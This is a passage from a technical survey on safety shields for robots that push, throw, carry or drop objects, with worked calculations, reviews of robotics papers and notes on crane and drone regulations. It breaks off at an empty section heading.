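The safety feature is a passivity filter. A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has received. The filter tracks energy with a variable called the *energy tank*, which fills as the arm's damping absorbs energy and drains when the controller puts extra energy into pushing. If the tank is at its lower limit and the controller's command would increase the force further, the filter makes the target point move only as fast as the arm. The spring between them then stretches no further, so the force stops growing.

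When a person held the rack still, the filter intervened after 0.20 s on a straight path and 0.47 s on a curved path. The robot continued after the person let go. In a simulation without the filter, the force kept rising until the obstacle disappeared.

The filter holds the force constant but doesn't remove it, so a clamped hand would stay under whatever pressure had built up. It also relies on the force the controller predicts, because a sensor at the wrist can't separate the robot's push from the person's. The filter limits only the energy the controller adds, and the model ignores the object's momentum. That is reasonable for a rack weighing less than half a kilogram, but a 60 kg cart moving at 0.6 m/s carries 10.8 J when it reaches the person, however much energy is in the tank.

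Cufino and colleagues also measured accuracy in 216 runs on another arm, with three surfaces, three loads, two paths and four average speeds between 0.03 and 0.08 m/s. The average error was 1.65 cm and 0.10 rad, or about 6°. At the highest speed, the errors exceeded the team's acceptable limits of 1.5 cm and 0.2 rad. Nobody touched the rack in these runs. A shield around such a controller would need a margin well above 1.65 cm, because the worst-case error is larger than the average.

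### Steering an object around obstacles

*Model-Based Adaptive Precision Control for Tabletop Planar Pushing Under Uncertain Dynamics* (Ahmadi and Akgun, 2025) describes a controller that does not need to be given the friction or pressure. It uses a neural network trained on a million simulated pushes of boxes with varying size, mass and friction. The network takes the last few pushes and their results as input, so its predictions can adapt to a particular box. The controller then samples possible pushes, predicts their results several steps ahead and favours those that best meet its objective.

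The controller adds a penalty to that cost when the box or the fingertip comes within 1 cm of an obstacle, and the penalty grows tenfold between 1 cm and contact. This discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out. If every sampled push leads to a collision, the controller still picks one. On the real robot, the prediction was also off by 4 to 5 mm per push on average, about half of the 1 cm margin.

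In ten real runs, five with one obstacle and five with two, the box reached its goal without a collision and stayed at least 1 cm from the obstacles. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a controller that collided in one run out of ten would still have about a 35% chance of completing ten runs without a collision. In harder simulated scenes, the controller had trouble when the box had to turn by more than 60° to fit through a narrow gap, and it got stuck in dead ends. The obstacles never moved, and the robot's speed was limited to 0.1 m/s. At that speed, a box with a friction coefficient of 0.5 coasts only 1 mm after the robot stops.

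The robot could move its fingertip to another side of the box between pushes. In simulation, the controller always got the box to within 1 cm of the target when it could switch sides, but did so in at most 32% of episodes when it had to keep to one contact point, even one chosen by hand. A pusher can't pull, so to correct an overshoot it has to break contact and push from another side. This is harmless with a sliding box, but a cart would keep rolling while the robot changed sides.

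### Checking the drift before letting go

In orbit, a released object doesn't slow down. In *Multi-Agent Transportation of Free-Flyers in Microgravity* (Marchesini, De Carli and colleagues, 2026), four free-flying robots push a load around a space station while a person steers. Each robot can only push, so to change the direction of the combined force, the robots have to let go and move to other places on the load. This takes up to 3 s, during which nothing controls the load.

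Their solution starts from a *backup arrangement*, four places from which the robots can push the load in any direction. It guarantees some deceleration $a_b$ away from any obstacle. If $h$ is the distance to the edge of the forbidden zone, the load can still stop in time as long as

$$b = \dot h + \sqrt{2a_b h} \ge 0,$$

leaving out a small smoothing term. This is the braking-distance formula written as a control barrier function. To cover the drift, they require the condition to hold at every moment of the next 3 s with no robot pushing:

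$$b^\star(x) = \min_{0\le\tau\le 3\,\text{s}} b\big(\phi(\tau, x)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $\phi(\tau,x)$ is the state that the load drifts to after time $\tau$.

Suppose the backup arrangement guarantees a deceleration of 0.1 m/s² and the load is 2 m from the zone. If the robots are already in that arrangement, the load may approach at up to 0.63 m/s. If they might let go, the limit is 0.4 m/s, because the load would drift 1.2 m in 3 s and the robots would then need the remaining 0.8 m to stop it.

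The robots may let go only while $b^\star$ is non-negative. If a second drift afterwards could take the load into the forbidden zone, they must move to the backup arrangement and stay there until it is safe to move again. Marchesini and colleagues prove that the load then never enters the forbidden zone. The step that fails for the cart holds here because the check covers the uncontrolled motion before it begins. A robot that needs 3 s to get round to the front of a rolling cart could use the same check, with coasting in place of drifting.

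The evidence so far is one reported simulation, with a 20 kg load and 10 N of thrust per robot. About 20 s into the run, the controller switched to the backup arrangement to avoid the station, and the lowest value of $b$ was 0.03, just within the safe range. The proof assumes that the controller has the correct mass for the load and that the robots' pushes have exactly the intended effect. If the load is 10% heavier than the controller's value, it needs 10% more distance to stop, and that extra distance isn't available at the speed limit.

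## What must be checked before a robot throws an object, and what if it drops one?

The free-flying robots in orbit regain control of their load after it drifts for at most 3 s. As Bombile and Billard point out, a robot that throws a box across a room never regains control of it, so a shield has to verify the whole flight before the robot lets go. Accidental drops are harder to plan for because they can happen whenever the robot is carrying something.

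### The last moment of control

The robot loses control of an object slightly before it leaves the gripper. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Planning for Multi-object Multi-target Throwing*, measured a release delay of 40 to 50 ms while the fingers of a robot hand opened. Liu and Billard, in *Robust Dexterous Throwing against Release Uncertainty*, give a delay of 100 ms for their gripper. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 16 cm in that time. A shield should treat the throw as final once the robot sends the command to open.

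Until the release command, the robot's fail-safe trajectory is to brake while holding the object. Stopping a 1 kg object from 3 m/s within 0.1 s takes 30 N, about three times its weight. If the grip is too weak for this, braking to cancel the throw may release the object anyway, in a direction nobody checked.

### Where a thrown object can land

A flying object is easier to predict than a pushed one because the floor plays no part until it lands. If the object is compact and heavy enough for air resistance not to matter, its flight depends only on gravity and on how it left the gripper. Suppose it leaves at height $z$ above the floor, with upward speed $v_z$ and horizontal speed $v_r$. The flight time and the horizontal distance are

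$$\Delta t = \frac{v_z + \sqrt{v_z^2 + 2gz}}{g}, \qquad d = v_r\,\Delta t.$$

An object released horizontally at 3 m/s from a height of 1.2 m flies for 0.49 s and lands 1.5 m away.

The actual release will differ a little from the planned one. Let $s$ be the moment of release, which may be up to $\varepsilon$ early or late, and let $P(s)$ and $V(s)$ contain all positions and velocities the object might have at that moment. The object's occupancy at time $t$ is then

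$$\mathcal{O}_o(t) = \bigcup_{|s|\le\varepsilon} \big\{\,p + v\,(t-s) - \tfrac12 g\,(t-s)^2\,\hat z \;\big|\; p\in P(s),\ v\in V(s)\big\} \oplus B.$$

Here $\hat z$ points upwards, and $\oplus$ means placing the ball $B$ at every point of the set. The object may tumble, so $B$ is large enough to hold it in any orientation. Until the latest possible release time, the shield must also allow for the object still being in the gripper.

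The next table shows how far apart the object and a person must be in the example, measured around the planned landing point at the moment of release.

| Cause | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Release speed is off by 0.2 m/s | 0.2 × 0.5 s | 0.10 m |
| Release is 20 ms early or late | 3 × 0.02 s | 0.06 m |
| Person moves at 1.6 m/s | 1.6 × 0.5 s | 0.80 m |
| **Total** | | **0.96 m** |

The size of the object, the required clearance and the 16 cm for a slow gripper are added to this margin. The margin is smaller nearer the robot because less time has passed. It is 0.51 m halfway through the flight, so the region the shield has to keep clear widens roughly like a cone.

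The person's movement accounts for more than four fifths of the total, so a more accurate arm would hardly shrink the region. A shorter flight helps more. If the robot throws the object with a downward speed of 1 m/s, the object lands after 0.40 s and the person's share falls to 0.64 m. But the horizontal speed then has to rise to 3.7 m/s for the object to reach the same spot, and it hits harder.

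The 0.06 m for timing is optimistic because it assumes the gripper moves at a constant velocity around the moment of release. Turcato, Giacomuzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Data efficient Robotic Object Throwing with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a delay changes the object's position, speed and direction at release. If the gripper is still accelerating at 20 m/s², a release 20 ms late adds 0.4 m/s to the object's speed, which moves the landing point by another 0.2 m.

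All these distances grow with longer throws. *Learning Whole-Body Kinetic Coordination for Wheeled-Quadruped Long-Range Throwing* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot on wheels trained to throw a tennis ball with an arm on its back. In simulation, its best throw left at 16.65 m/s and went 28.25 m. Such a ball is in the air for 2.1 s, long enough for a person to cover 3.3 m. The average simulated throw went 17.2 m, with a spread of 2.4 m either way. On real ground, the average distance ranged from 15.8 m on a rough road to 18.7 m on a flat surface, including the robot's run-up. Few indoor spaces have that much room to keep clear, and the robot would also have to detect people nearly 30 m away.

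Wu and colleagues ignored air resistance when they calculated the simulated distances from the release speed, so a real tennis ball would fall short of 28 m. A throw planner needs to correct this error, but a shield can instead check every amount of drag from zero to a plausible maximum. Zhu and colleagues also treat their objects as points without drag, which they say works for small dense blocks and less well for light objects. An empty carton also needs a sideways margin, because a draught can push it off course.

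### Planning backwards from the target

To plan a throw, a robot has to solve the flight equations in reverse, from where the object should land to how it should leave the gripper. Liu, Nayak and Billard (2022), in *A Solution to Adaptive Mobile Manipulator Throwing*, do this with a *backward reachable tube*, the set of all release states from which the object eventually reaches the target:

$$\text{BRT} = \{x_0 \mid \exists\, t\ge 0:\ \zeta_{x_0}(t)\in\mathcal{X}_l\}.$$

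The release state $x_0$ consists of the distance to the target, the height and the two components of velocity. $\zeta_{x_0}(t)$ is the flight that starts from $x_0$, and $\mathcal{X}_l$ is the set of acceptable landings. In the simulation, the ball had to enter a box 25 cm across with a horizontal speed between 0.2 and 2 m/s, so that it would not bounce out, and a downward speed between 2 and 5 m/s.

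The researchers picked 2,160 acceptable landings and ran each flight backwards for a second, which gave them 75,000 valid release states. They trained a neural network to tell valid states from invalid ones, and built a dictionary of how fast the arm can move its hand at each height and in each direction. To plan a throw, the robot searches for a release state that the network classifies as valid and the arm can achieve, which takes about a millisecond. The simulation assumed a perfect grasp, a gripper that opens instantly and an arm that follows its plan exactly.

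A shield could use the same idea with people in place of the box. Let $\mathcal{H}(t)$ contain every state in which the object is too close to somewhere a person could be at time $t$. Tracing flights backwards from $\mathcal{H}(t)$ gives the forbidden release states. The robot may throw only if its release errors cannot produce any of these states.

The sampling method is unsuitable for this, however, because sampled flights leave gaps in the tube. When the target is a box, a gap only makes the robot overlook a throw it could have made, but when the target is a person, the shield permits a throw that hits them. The neural network can also be wrong in either direction. It is safer to plan backwards and then verify the chosen throw forwards, using the occupancy formula and hard bounds on the errors. Checking one throw this way needs little computation because the flight has an exact formula.

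Zhu and colleagues extend the planner to arms bolted to the floor and to throwing several objects in one swing. Their robot hand holds two small wooden cubes and throws them into two boxes. Finding possible release states for one box takes under 5 ms. On the real arm, choosing the two throws together cut the motion from 5.2 to 3.7 s, but the thorough search took 70 s on average. People may have moved by then, so a shield must repeat its check just before each release. A quicker search replans in under 100 ms when someone moves a box during the swing. A shield could use this fast replanning to keep hold of the second cube if someone steps in front of the second box after the first throw.

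### Compensating for a slow gripper

If an object might leave the gripper at any time during a 100 ms window, where it lands depends on when it leaves. At a steady 3 m/s, the landing point moves by 30 cm over the window. Liu and Billard (2024), in *Tube Acceleration*, choose the arm's motion so that the landing point stays nearly the same. The arm moves through release states that all lie in the backward reachable tube, so the exact moment of release matters much less.

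In the example, the object needs 0.49 s to fall, so its horizontal speed has to equal the remaining distance divided by 0.49 s. As the gripper moves towards the target, that distance shrinks and the gripper has to slow down. The required deceleration at the start is

$$\frac{v}{\Delta t} = \frac{3}{0.49} = 6.1\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

If the gripper slows at this constant rate, an object that leaves at the end of the window lands only 3 cm from one that leaves at the start.

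A real arm has several joints, so Liu and Billard search for a constant acceleration of each joint that keeps the object in the tube for the whole window. The search takes about 20 ms. In tests with a variety of objects, 97% of throws in a single vertical plane succeeded, even though the planner used a simple flight model.

The method solves only part of the problem for bystanders. The object lands in nearly the same place, but it may land 0.1 s later and take a slightly different path. A shield still has to check all the paths, and a person can move another 16 cm in that time.

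Turcato and colleagues instead assume that the delay lies somewhere in an interval, which they estimate from where earlier throws landed. A shield needs an interval like this, but theirs is the one that fits the observed landings best on average, so an unusually long delay could fall outside it.

The final milliseconds of contact before release are hard to model. *Throwing a Tight Spiral American Football by a Humanoid Robot* (2026) notes that much earlier work assumes instant release, and that existing models of a two-finger gripper do not capture how a ball rolls and slides across several fingers. *AthenaZero* (2026), which describes a two-armed robot, also reports that the release of a ball is very hard to model. After detailed measurements, the robot hit an area 25 cm square from 5 m or more. It improved its aim by measuring each miss and adjusting the next throw. That works for hitting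 a target, but a shield must approve the first throw as well.

Other results suggest that the errors in the worked example are realistic. The Association for Advancing Automation describes a legged robot whose throws missed a target 6 m away by an average of 0.276 m. Plant Services' *AI teaches robot to throw like a pro* explains that this robot uses an extension of tube acceleration and a fast second controller that corrects the arm's motion. In the trials by Zhu and colleagues, only 14 of 20 cubes landed in boxes 30 cm wide, although the arm's maximum range was about 1.5 m. They attribute the misses mainly to the assumption of instant release.

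### Hitting the target and missing people

A successful throw can still hurt someone. In temporal logic, the task is an "eventually" formula and the safety rule an "always" formula:

$$\mathcal{F}_{[0,T]}\,\text{in\_box}_o \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{G}_{[0,T]}\,\text{clear}_{oh}.$$

An object that grazes a person on its way into the box satisfies the first formula but violates the second. One that misses the box and lands on an empty floor does the opposite. The backward reachable tube captures only the first formula, because its definition places no condition on the flight before the landing. Turcato and colleagues likewise train their robot on the landing position alone and state that the path does not matter for the task.

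In *Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments*, Kasaei, Voncina and Kasaei (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to throw a milk carton into a basket without hitting any of up to five randomly placed obstacles. A person first guided the arm through a throwing motion. The learned policy then adjusts four parameters of that motion: the start and end angles of the shoulder, the duration of the swing and the moment of release. The policy's input is a 15-by-15 grid of the scene in which the basket has positive values and the obstacles have negative ones.

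The next table gives the share of simulated throws that succeeded with the best of three learning algorithms. The policy was trained only on the milk carton.

| Object | No obstacles | 1 obstacle | 3 obstacles | 5 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk carton | 97% | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| Banana | 94% | 94% | 90% | 83% |
| Drink can | 93% | 91% | 90% | 82% |
| Sneaker | 94% | 93% | 93% | 87% |

On a real robot with three obstacles, 14 of 20 sneaker throws landed in a basket of the original size, and 18 of 20 landed in one 1.5 times as wide. With a version of the policy that received a list of obstacle positions instead of the grid, 12 and 14 throws landed, respectively. The grid appears to help, though 20 throws are too few to measure a small difference.

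These figures count throws that land in the basket, so they don't show how many of the misses hit an obstacle. Kasaei and colleagues report that some did, usually after a low, flat throw, and that the object then fell short or bounced unpredictably. They also list the gripper opening late and an unstable grasp among the causes of failure on the real robot.

The training detects a collision by checking whether an obstacle has moved by the end of the throw, which would be unreliable around people. This check misses a milk carton that glances off a heavy crate without shifting it, and it could miss a drink can that hits someone in the face, because the person may barely move. People also move by themselves, so movement alone could not show whether the object had hit them. The clearance predicate avoids both problems because it uses the object's distance from the person during the flight.

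The reward also penalises collisions too little. A throw scores 1 if it lands in the basket without moving an obstacle, about 0.08 if it misses by 30 cm without moving one, and 0 if it moves an obstacle. If the object ends up half a metre farther from the basket than it started, the score is about −0.9, even if it lands harmlessly in an empty corner. Training therefore favours moving an obstacle over some harmless misses. If the obstacles were people, the penalty for hitting one would have to be far larger than for any miss.

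The policy also throws even when no safe path exists, because its four numbers only change how the arm throws and cannot cancel the throw. A shield could cancel unsafe throws by checking each proposed throw and keeping the gripper closed if the check fails.

### Throwing to a person

In juggling, the object is supposed to reach a person. Kober, Glisson and Mistry (2012), in *Playing Catch and Juggling with a Humanoid Robot*, built a robot for theme parks that catches a ball and throws it back. They describe this as a way for visitors and the robot to interact physically at a safe distance. Participants stood 2.5 m away, and the robot made the same throw regardless of where they stood. The distance protected people from the arm, and the ball's small size and softness protected them when it was thrown.

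A ball that travels 2.5 m and arrives at the height it left needs a speed of at least 5 m/s. A 100 g ball at that speed carries 1.2 J, more than twice the 0.49 J limit for a blunt contact with the hand. People catch such balls without pain because the ball deforms and the hand gives way. The limit is for unintended contacts, but the same ball might cause one by hitting a visitor who has just turned to talk to a friend.

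In *Catch, Throw, Repeat* (Lippert, Ploeger and colleagues, 2026), eight jugglers exchanged up to three balls with a robot arm that ends in a funnel. The jugglers stood outside the arm's reach and used balls that absorb much of an impact. The exchanges succeeded 87% of the time with one ball and 75% of the time with three. The planner's conditions cover where the ball should land, how long it should fly and how it leaves the funnel, but none of them keeps the ball away from the partner's head.

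The robot also commits to a throw when it catches the ball. It updates its plan about 20 times a second while it waits for the ball, but not between the catch and the release, so the throw would go ahead even if the partner stepped forward during that time. With two or three balls, the most common failure was a collision between balls, because the planner does not account for those already in the air. After such a collision, a ball can go almost anywhere near the two partners.

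The handover exemption from the temporal-logic rule permits contact with the hand of a receiver who is reaching for the object. In an ordinary handover, the robot can watch the receiver and keep hold of the object if they look away. With a throw, the robot has to rely on what the receiver will do half a second later. A designer should therefore use the exemption for throws only when the object would be harmless if it hit the receiver's face.

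### Every point along a carry

When a robot carries an object, the object might fall at any time. Its *fall set* is the region it could pass through after a drop at any moment of the carry:

$$\bigcup_{s\in[0,T]}\ \bigcup_{0\le\tau\le\Delta t(s)} \big\{p(s) + v(s)\,\tau - \tfrac12 g\tau^2\,\hat z\big\} \oplus B,$$

where $p(s)$ and $v(s)$ are the object's planned position and velocity at time $s$, $T$ is the duration of the carry and $\Delta t(s)$ is the time to fall from there to the floor. Each part of the union is a throw that the robot did not intend.

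A dropped object can land outside the strip of floor below the robot's path, because it keeps its speed when the grip fails and lands some way ahead. If the arm swings the object at 1 m/s in a circle with a radius of 0.8 m and drops it from a height of 1.2 m, it lands up to 14 cm outside the circle. Braking doesn't remove the problem, because the object may slip out just as the arm starts to slow down and continue at full speed.

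For a shield, the timing matters as well as the place, because an object dropped at time $s$ reaches each point at time $s+\tau$, and the person may have moved by then. The table shows this for a robot that carries an object in a straight line at 1 m/s.

| Carrying height | Time to fall | Object lands ahead by | Person can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0.49 s | 0.49 m | 0.79 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.32 s | 0.32 m | 0.51 m |
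| 0.1 m | 0.14 s | 0.14 m | 0.23 m |

At a carrying height of 1.2 m, a person straight ahead has to be about 1.3 m away, and a person beside the robot about 0.8 m, not counting the size of the object. At 10 cm, the distances are 0.37 m and 0.23 m, and the object also lands much more gently. The simplest precaution is to carry things low and lift them only where nobody is near.

A strict rule would prevent a robot from working with someone at a table, because any part it holds above the table could fall on a hand that reaches in. The energy rule can allow an exception for a light object held a few centimetres above the surface.

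### Bounces

Tracking ends only once an object has settled, so the rule still covers a dropped tool after it hits the floor. The tool's direction after the first bounce depends on which corner lands first. A shield can't predict this direction, but it can limit how far the tool travels.

Suppose the tool keeps at most a fraction $e$ of its speed at each impact. An object that leaves level ground at speed $u$ travels at most $u^2/g$ before it lands again. Adding up all the bounces after a fall from height $h$ gives

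$$R \le \frac{2h\,e^2}{1-e^2}.$$

For a drop from 1.2 m, the tool stays within 0.8 m of the first impact if $e = 0.5$, and within 2.3 m if $e = 0.7$. The object thrown at 3 m/s hits the floor faster, so it stays within 1.1 m if $e = 0.5$. After bouncing, a round object rolls on, and the coasting formula for carts applies. The bound also leaves out spin. An impact can turn spin into speed, so a spinning object needs a larger radius.

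If a shield had to keep this whole circle clear of people, a robot could seldom carry anything at waist height indoors. But the object loses energy with every impact. With $e = 0.5$, it keeps at most a quarter of its energy after the first bounce and a sixteenth after the second. The shield can reasonably apply the clearance rule until the first impact and the energy rule afterwards, unless the object is sharp or could break.

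### Should a shield assume that the grip can always fail?

A worst-case shield would assume the robot might drop the object at any moment. Its guarantee doesn't depend on how good the gripper is, so it needs no data about the gripper. But it treats a bolted-on tool the same as a wet bottle, and it forbids much ordinary work near people.

The alternative is to estimate how often the grip fails. Suppose a robot drops one object in 10,000 carries, and someone is inside the fall set 5% of the time. If the two were independent, one carry in 200,000 would hit someone. A robot that makes 1,000 carries a day would hit someone about every 200 days, which is too often for a heavy casting but might be acceptable for an empty cardboard box.

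Dropping an object and having a person nearby are probably not independent events. Emergency stops strain a weak grip, and they happen mostly when someone steps in front of the robot. The real rate of drops near people could therefore be much higher than the product of the two probabilities. The drop rate also takes a long time to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a gripper drops fewer than one object in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 carries without a drop. If a warehouse robot keeps handling new objects, the tester would need this evidence for each kind of object, or a good reason to group them.

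A reasonable compromise is to base the requirement on how much harm a drop could do. If the object could seriously injure someone, the shield should cover the case where the grip fails, unless a separate latch or tether holds the object. For light and soft objects, an estimated failure rate is enough. In both cases, the failure rate should come from tests that include emergency stops.

### Laws about falling and dropped objects

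Lawmakers have faced the same choice with cranes, drones and machinery. The simplest rule bans release. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2019/947 forbids dropping any material from drones in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. A program could enforce this without knowing where anyone is. The US rule for small drones, 14 CFR 107.23, forbids only drops that create an undue hazard to people or property. To apply it, a program would need the fall set and a threshold for "undue".

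EU machinery law leaves even more to the designer. The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, keeps the directive's requirements on falling or ejected objects. Neither law sets a distance or energy limit for such objects, so designers have no legal figure to use in shield calculations.

The US rules for cranes on construction sites come closest to a fall set. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), as quoted in the trade magazine Modern Contractor Solutions, defines the *fall zone* as the area where it is "reasonably foreseeable" that suspended materials could fall in an accident, which includes more than the ground directly below the load. The magazine reports that training often describes the zone as only the ground directly below the load, and that falling objects caused 42% of work-related deaths involving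 cranes.

OSHA's *Keeping clear of the load* (2010) limits workers' exposure to crane loads regardless of how likely a load is to fall. Crane operators must use routes that expose as few workers as possible to the load, where such routes are available. While a load hangs still, only workers who are hooking, unhooking or guiding it, attaching it to a structure, or operating a concrete hopper or bucket may be in the fall zone. When the crane sets a load down, only the workers needed to receive it may be there.

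Other crane rules use a narrower area. OSHA's *Free fall and controlled load lowering* (2010) forbids letting a load fall freely on its line while a worker is directly under it. According to J. J. Keller (2026), a publisher of compliance guidance, OSHA's rules for general industry forbid working or walking under a suspended load but set no minimum distance from a lift, so employers have to work one out from factors such as the load's weight, swing and direction of travel.

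None of these crane rules was written for a robot arm, but the construction rule has a useful structure. Workers who hook, guide or first connect a load may stand in the fall zone only if a qualified rigger has secured it against shifting and the hooks have self-closing latches or an equivalent. In temporal logic, a similar rule for a robot would be

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\text{held}_o \Rightarrow \neg\text{in\_fall\_set}_{oh} \vee (\text{needed}_h \wedge \text{secured}_o)\big).$$

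Here $\text{needed}_h$ is true if the task requires that person to be near the object, and $\text{secured}_o$ is true if something other than the gripper's force would stop the object from falling. A robot could then lower an engine on a latched hook towards the mechanic guiding it into place, but it would have to wait for anyone else to leave the fall set.

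## What can a shield do without a model of how objects move?

An exact formula gives the path of a thrown box, and analytic bounds cover a single crate pushed across a floor. Neither helps much when a robot reaches into a full pantry, where each bottle it nudges may push others. There, a shield can learn from data which actions are unsafe, or it can use a rough model and measure that model's error.

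### Why a crowded shelf is hard to predict

Ten bottles form 45 pairs, and if each pair either touches or doesn't, there are about 35 trillion combinations of contacts. Geometry rules out most of them, but each of the rest has its own equations of motion. Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Nudge* that physics models of dense contact are often too slow to use while a robot is moving.

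How even a single bottle responds to a push depends on things a camera cannot measure. If a robot slowly pushes a bottle of radius $r$ at height $z$ above the shelf, the bottle slides when $z < r/\mu$ and tips otherwise, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between the bottle and the shelf. A bottle with a radius of 5 cm, pushed at a height of 8 cm, slides if $\mu$ is 0.5 and tips if it is 0.7. Once the bottle presses on a neighbour, the neighbour's weight and friction matter too.

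### Scoring each bottle separately

Jin and colleagues propose *Dense Contact Barrier Functions*, which permit contact and are learned by a neural network. In their test, failure means a bottle tilts by more than 15°.

To check an action with an ordinary barrier function $h$, a shield has to predict the next state of both the robot and the object. The robot's next state is easy to calculate, but the object's would require the missing model. Jin and colleagues therefore train a network $B$ to estimate the result directly:

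$$B(r^{t+1}, O^t) \approx h(r^{t+1}, o^{t+1}).$$

Here $r^{t+1}$ is the robot's state after the action, $o^{t+1}$ is the object's unknown next state, and $O^t$ is the object's position and tilt over the last few time steps. This history partly makes up for what the robot can't measure. For example, if a bottle drifts left when the robot pushes it straight ahead, it is probably pressing against another bottle.

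The network takes positions relative to one bottle, so the same network works for every bottle on the shelf. The shield runs it once per bottle and keeps the lowest score:

$$B_{\text{global}} = \min_i B(r_i^{t+1}, O_i^t).$$

If 39 bottles score 0.4 and the fortieth scores −0.1, the global score is −0.1 and the shield rejects the action. It then samples nearby actions, discards those with a negative score and picks the remaining one closest to the original. Forty bottles take forty evaluations, however many of them touch. In practice, checking only the bottles near the robot and those that have moved recently is often enough.

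Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties, each averaged over its samples:

$$\underbrace{[-B]_+}_{\text{safe samples}}, \qquad \underbrace{[B]_+}_{\text{unsafe samples}}, \qquad \underbrace{[(1-\gamma)B - B' + \sigma]_+}_{\text{all samples}},$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $B'$ is the score one step later. The first two penalise scores with the wrong sign. The third penalises a score that falls too fast, with $\gamma$ setting the permitted rate and $\sigma$ adding a margin.

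The 9.6 million samples, each a pair of successive states, came from simulated scenes with only four bottles. The robot was driven by a simple controller that steps back when a bottle nears the tilt limit. Because this controller handled tight spots badly, the first version of the network rejected many harmless pushes and often left the robot stuck.

A refinement step corrects this. It takes recorded scenes with scores near zero, restarts the simulator from them and applies the action with the highest global score for up to four steps. It then relabels the states according to whether a bottle tilted too far, and retrains the network. A state that looked unsafe only because the first controller handled it badly can now count as safe. Jin and colleagues repeated the refinement for 47 batches of data.

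### What the margin would guarantee

The margin $\sigma$ serves the same purpose as the allowance for model error in the ship-mounted crane's barrier condition, and it would give a guarantee if that error had a known bound. Suppose the prediction of the object's next state is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit change in that state. The true value of $h$ is then at most $L\varepsilon$ below the predicted value. If $\sigma \ge L\varepsilon$, any action predicted to meet the barrier condition with margin $\sigma$ will in fact meet the condition without the margin. For example, if $L$ is 2 per metre and the prediction is accurate to within 5 mm, a margin of 0.01 is enough.

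Jin and colleagues used margins of 0.01 and 0.02 but don't report a value for $L$ or $\varepsilon$. The error would be hard to measure because the network outputs only a score, not a predicted position that a tester could compare with the real one. Training penalises violations of the barrier condition only at sampled states, and even there it doesn't rule them out. The margin makes the filter more conservative but doesn't yet prove that the barrier condition holds.

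### From four bottles to forty

In the test, a simulated arm had to reach a random point without tilting any bottle past 15°. Its hand moved only in a horizontal plane. The bottles were all the same size but varied in mass and friction. Jin and colleagues ran each method 100 times with 4, 10, 20 and 40 bottles.

With a margin of 0.02, every run with 4 or 10 bottles stayed safe. Some runs with 20 and 40 bottles failed, but only narrowly. The table gives the average of the largest tilt in the failed runs.

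| Bottles | No filter | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.8° | no failures |
| 10 | 68.5° | no failures |
| 20 | 68.2° | 17.7° |
| 40 | 46.4° | 18.9° |

A uniform bottle of this shape, 20 cm tall and 10 cm wide, falls over if it tilts past 26.6°. One that reaches 18.9° would normally rock back upright, whereas the unfiltered robot knocked bottles over. The results with few bottles are good, but 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

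The controller that steps back near the limit regularly tilted bottles too far. Two other methods, the network before refinement and a classical method that treats objects as if they repelled the robot, were safe but often froze well short of the goal in dense scenes.

A network trained on four bottles copes with forty, which is impressive, but all training and testing took place in simulation, where the exact tilt of every bottle is available. On a real shelf, the robot would have to estimate tilt from camera images, even for a bottle hidden behind three others. Objects of different shapes would need new training data. The method accepts any failure condition on an object's state, so a designer could replace the tilt limit with a minimum distance from a person, but the training scenes would then have to include moving people.

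### Learning what failure looks like

Some failures are hard to express in coordinates. If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, the sweets spill, but no simple formula tells us when the spill becomes unavoidable. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) let people point out such failures in images.

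Their filter relies on a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the *latent state*, $z$) and predicts how each action changes it. They trained this model on 1,300 recordings of a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag cleanly, and in 150 it spilled some Skittles. They labeled the images that showed a spill by hand, then trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ to give negative values for those images and positive values for the rest.

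The classifier detects a spill only after it has happened. To find the point of no return, Nakamura and colleagues compute a value function:

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted latent state after action $a$. $V$ is the worst value of $\ell$ that will ever occur if the robot takes the safest action from now on. If it is negative, the world model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over, but $V$ was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

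The latent state for the bag has nearly 100,000 numbers, far too many for an exact solution, so a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates $V$ and the safest action. The algorithm learns by trial and error entirely inside the world model, so this training spills no more sweets. During a run, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and allows it if $V$ stays above a small threshold. Otherwise, the robot takes the safest action.

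Nakamura and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car for which they could calculate the exact answer. The image-based filter avoided a crash in 240 of the 250 starting states where a crash was avoidable. A version that received the car's true position avoided one in 246.

The test on the real arm used a control policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. The filter did not interfere with a better policy, which lost one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

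The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer, probably because the image encoder worked on the new bags but the predicted motion was wrong for them. Nakamura and colleagues state that the method has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function may each be wrong. At best, the filter avoids what its world model represents as failure.

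A later version, *AnySafe* (2025), lets a user specify the failure with an image during operation. Another, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025), replaces the abrupt switch between actions with a smooth correction, which doubled the rate of completed tasks.

### When the world model is wrong

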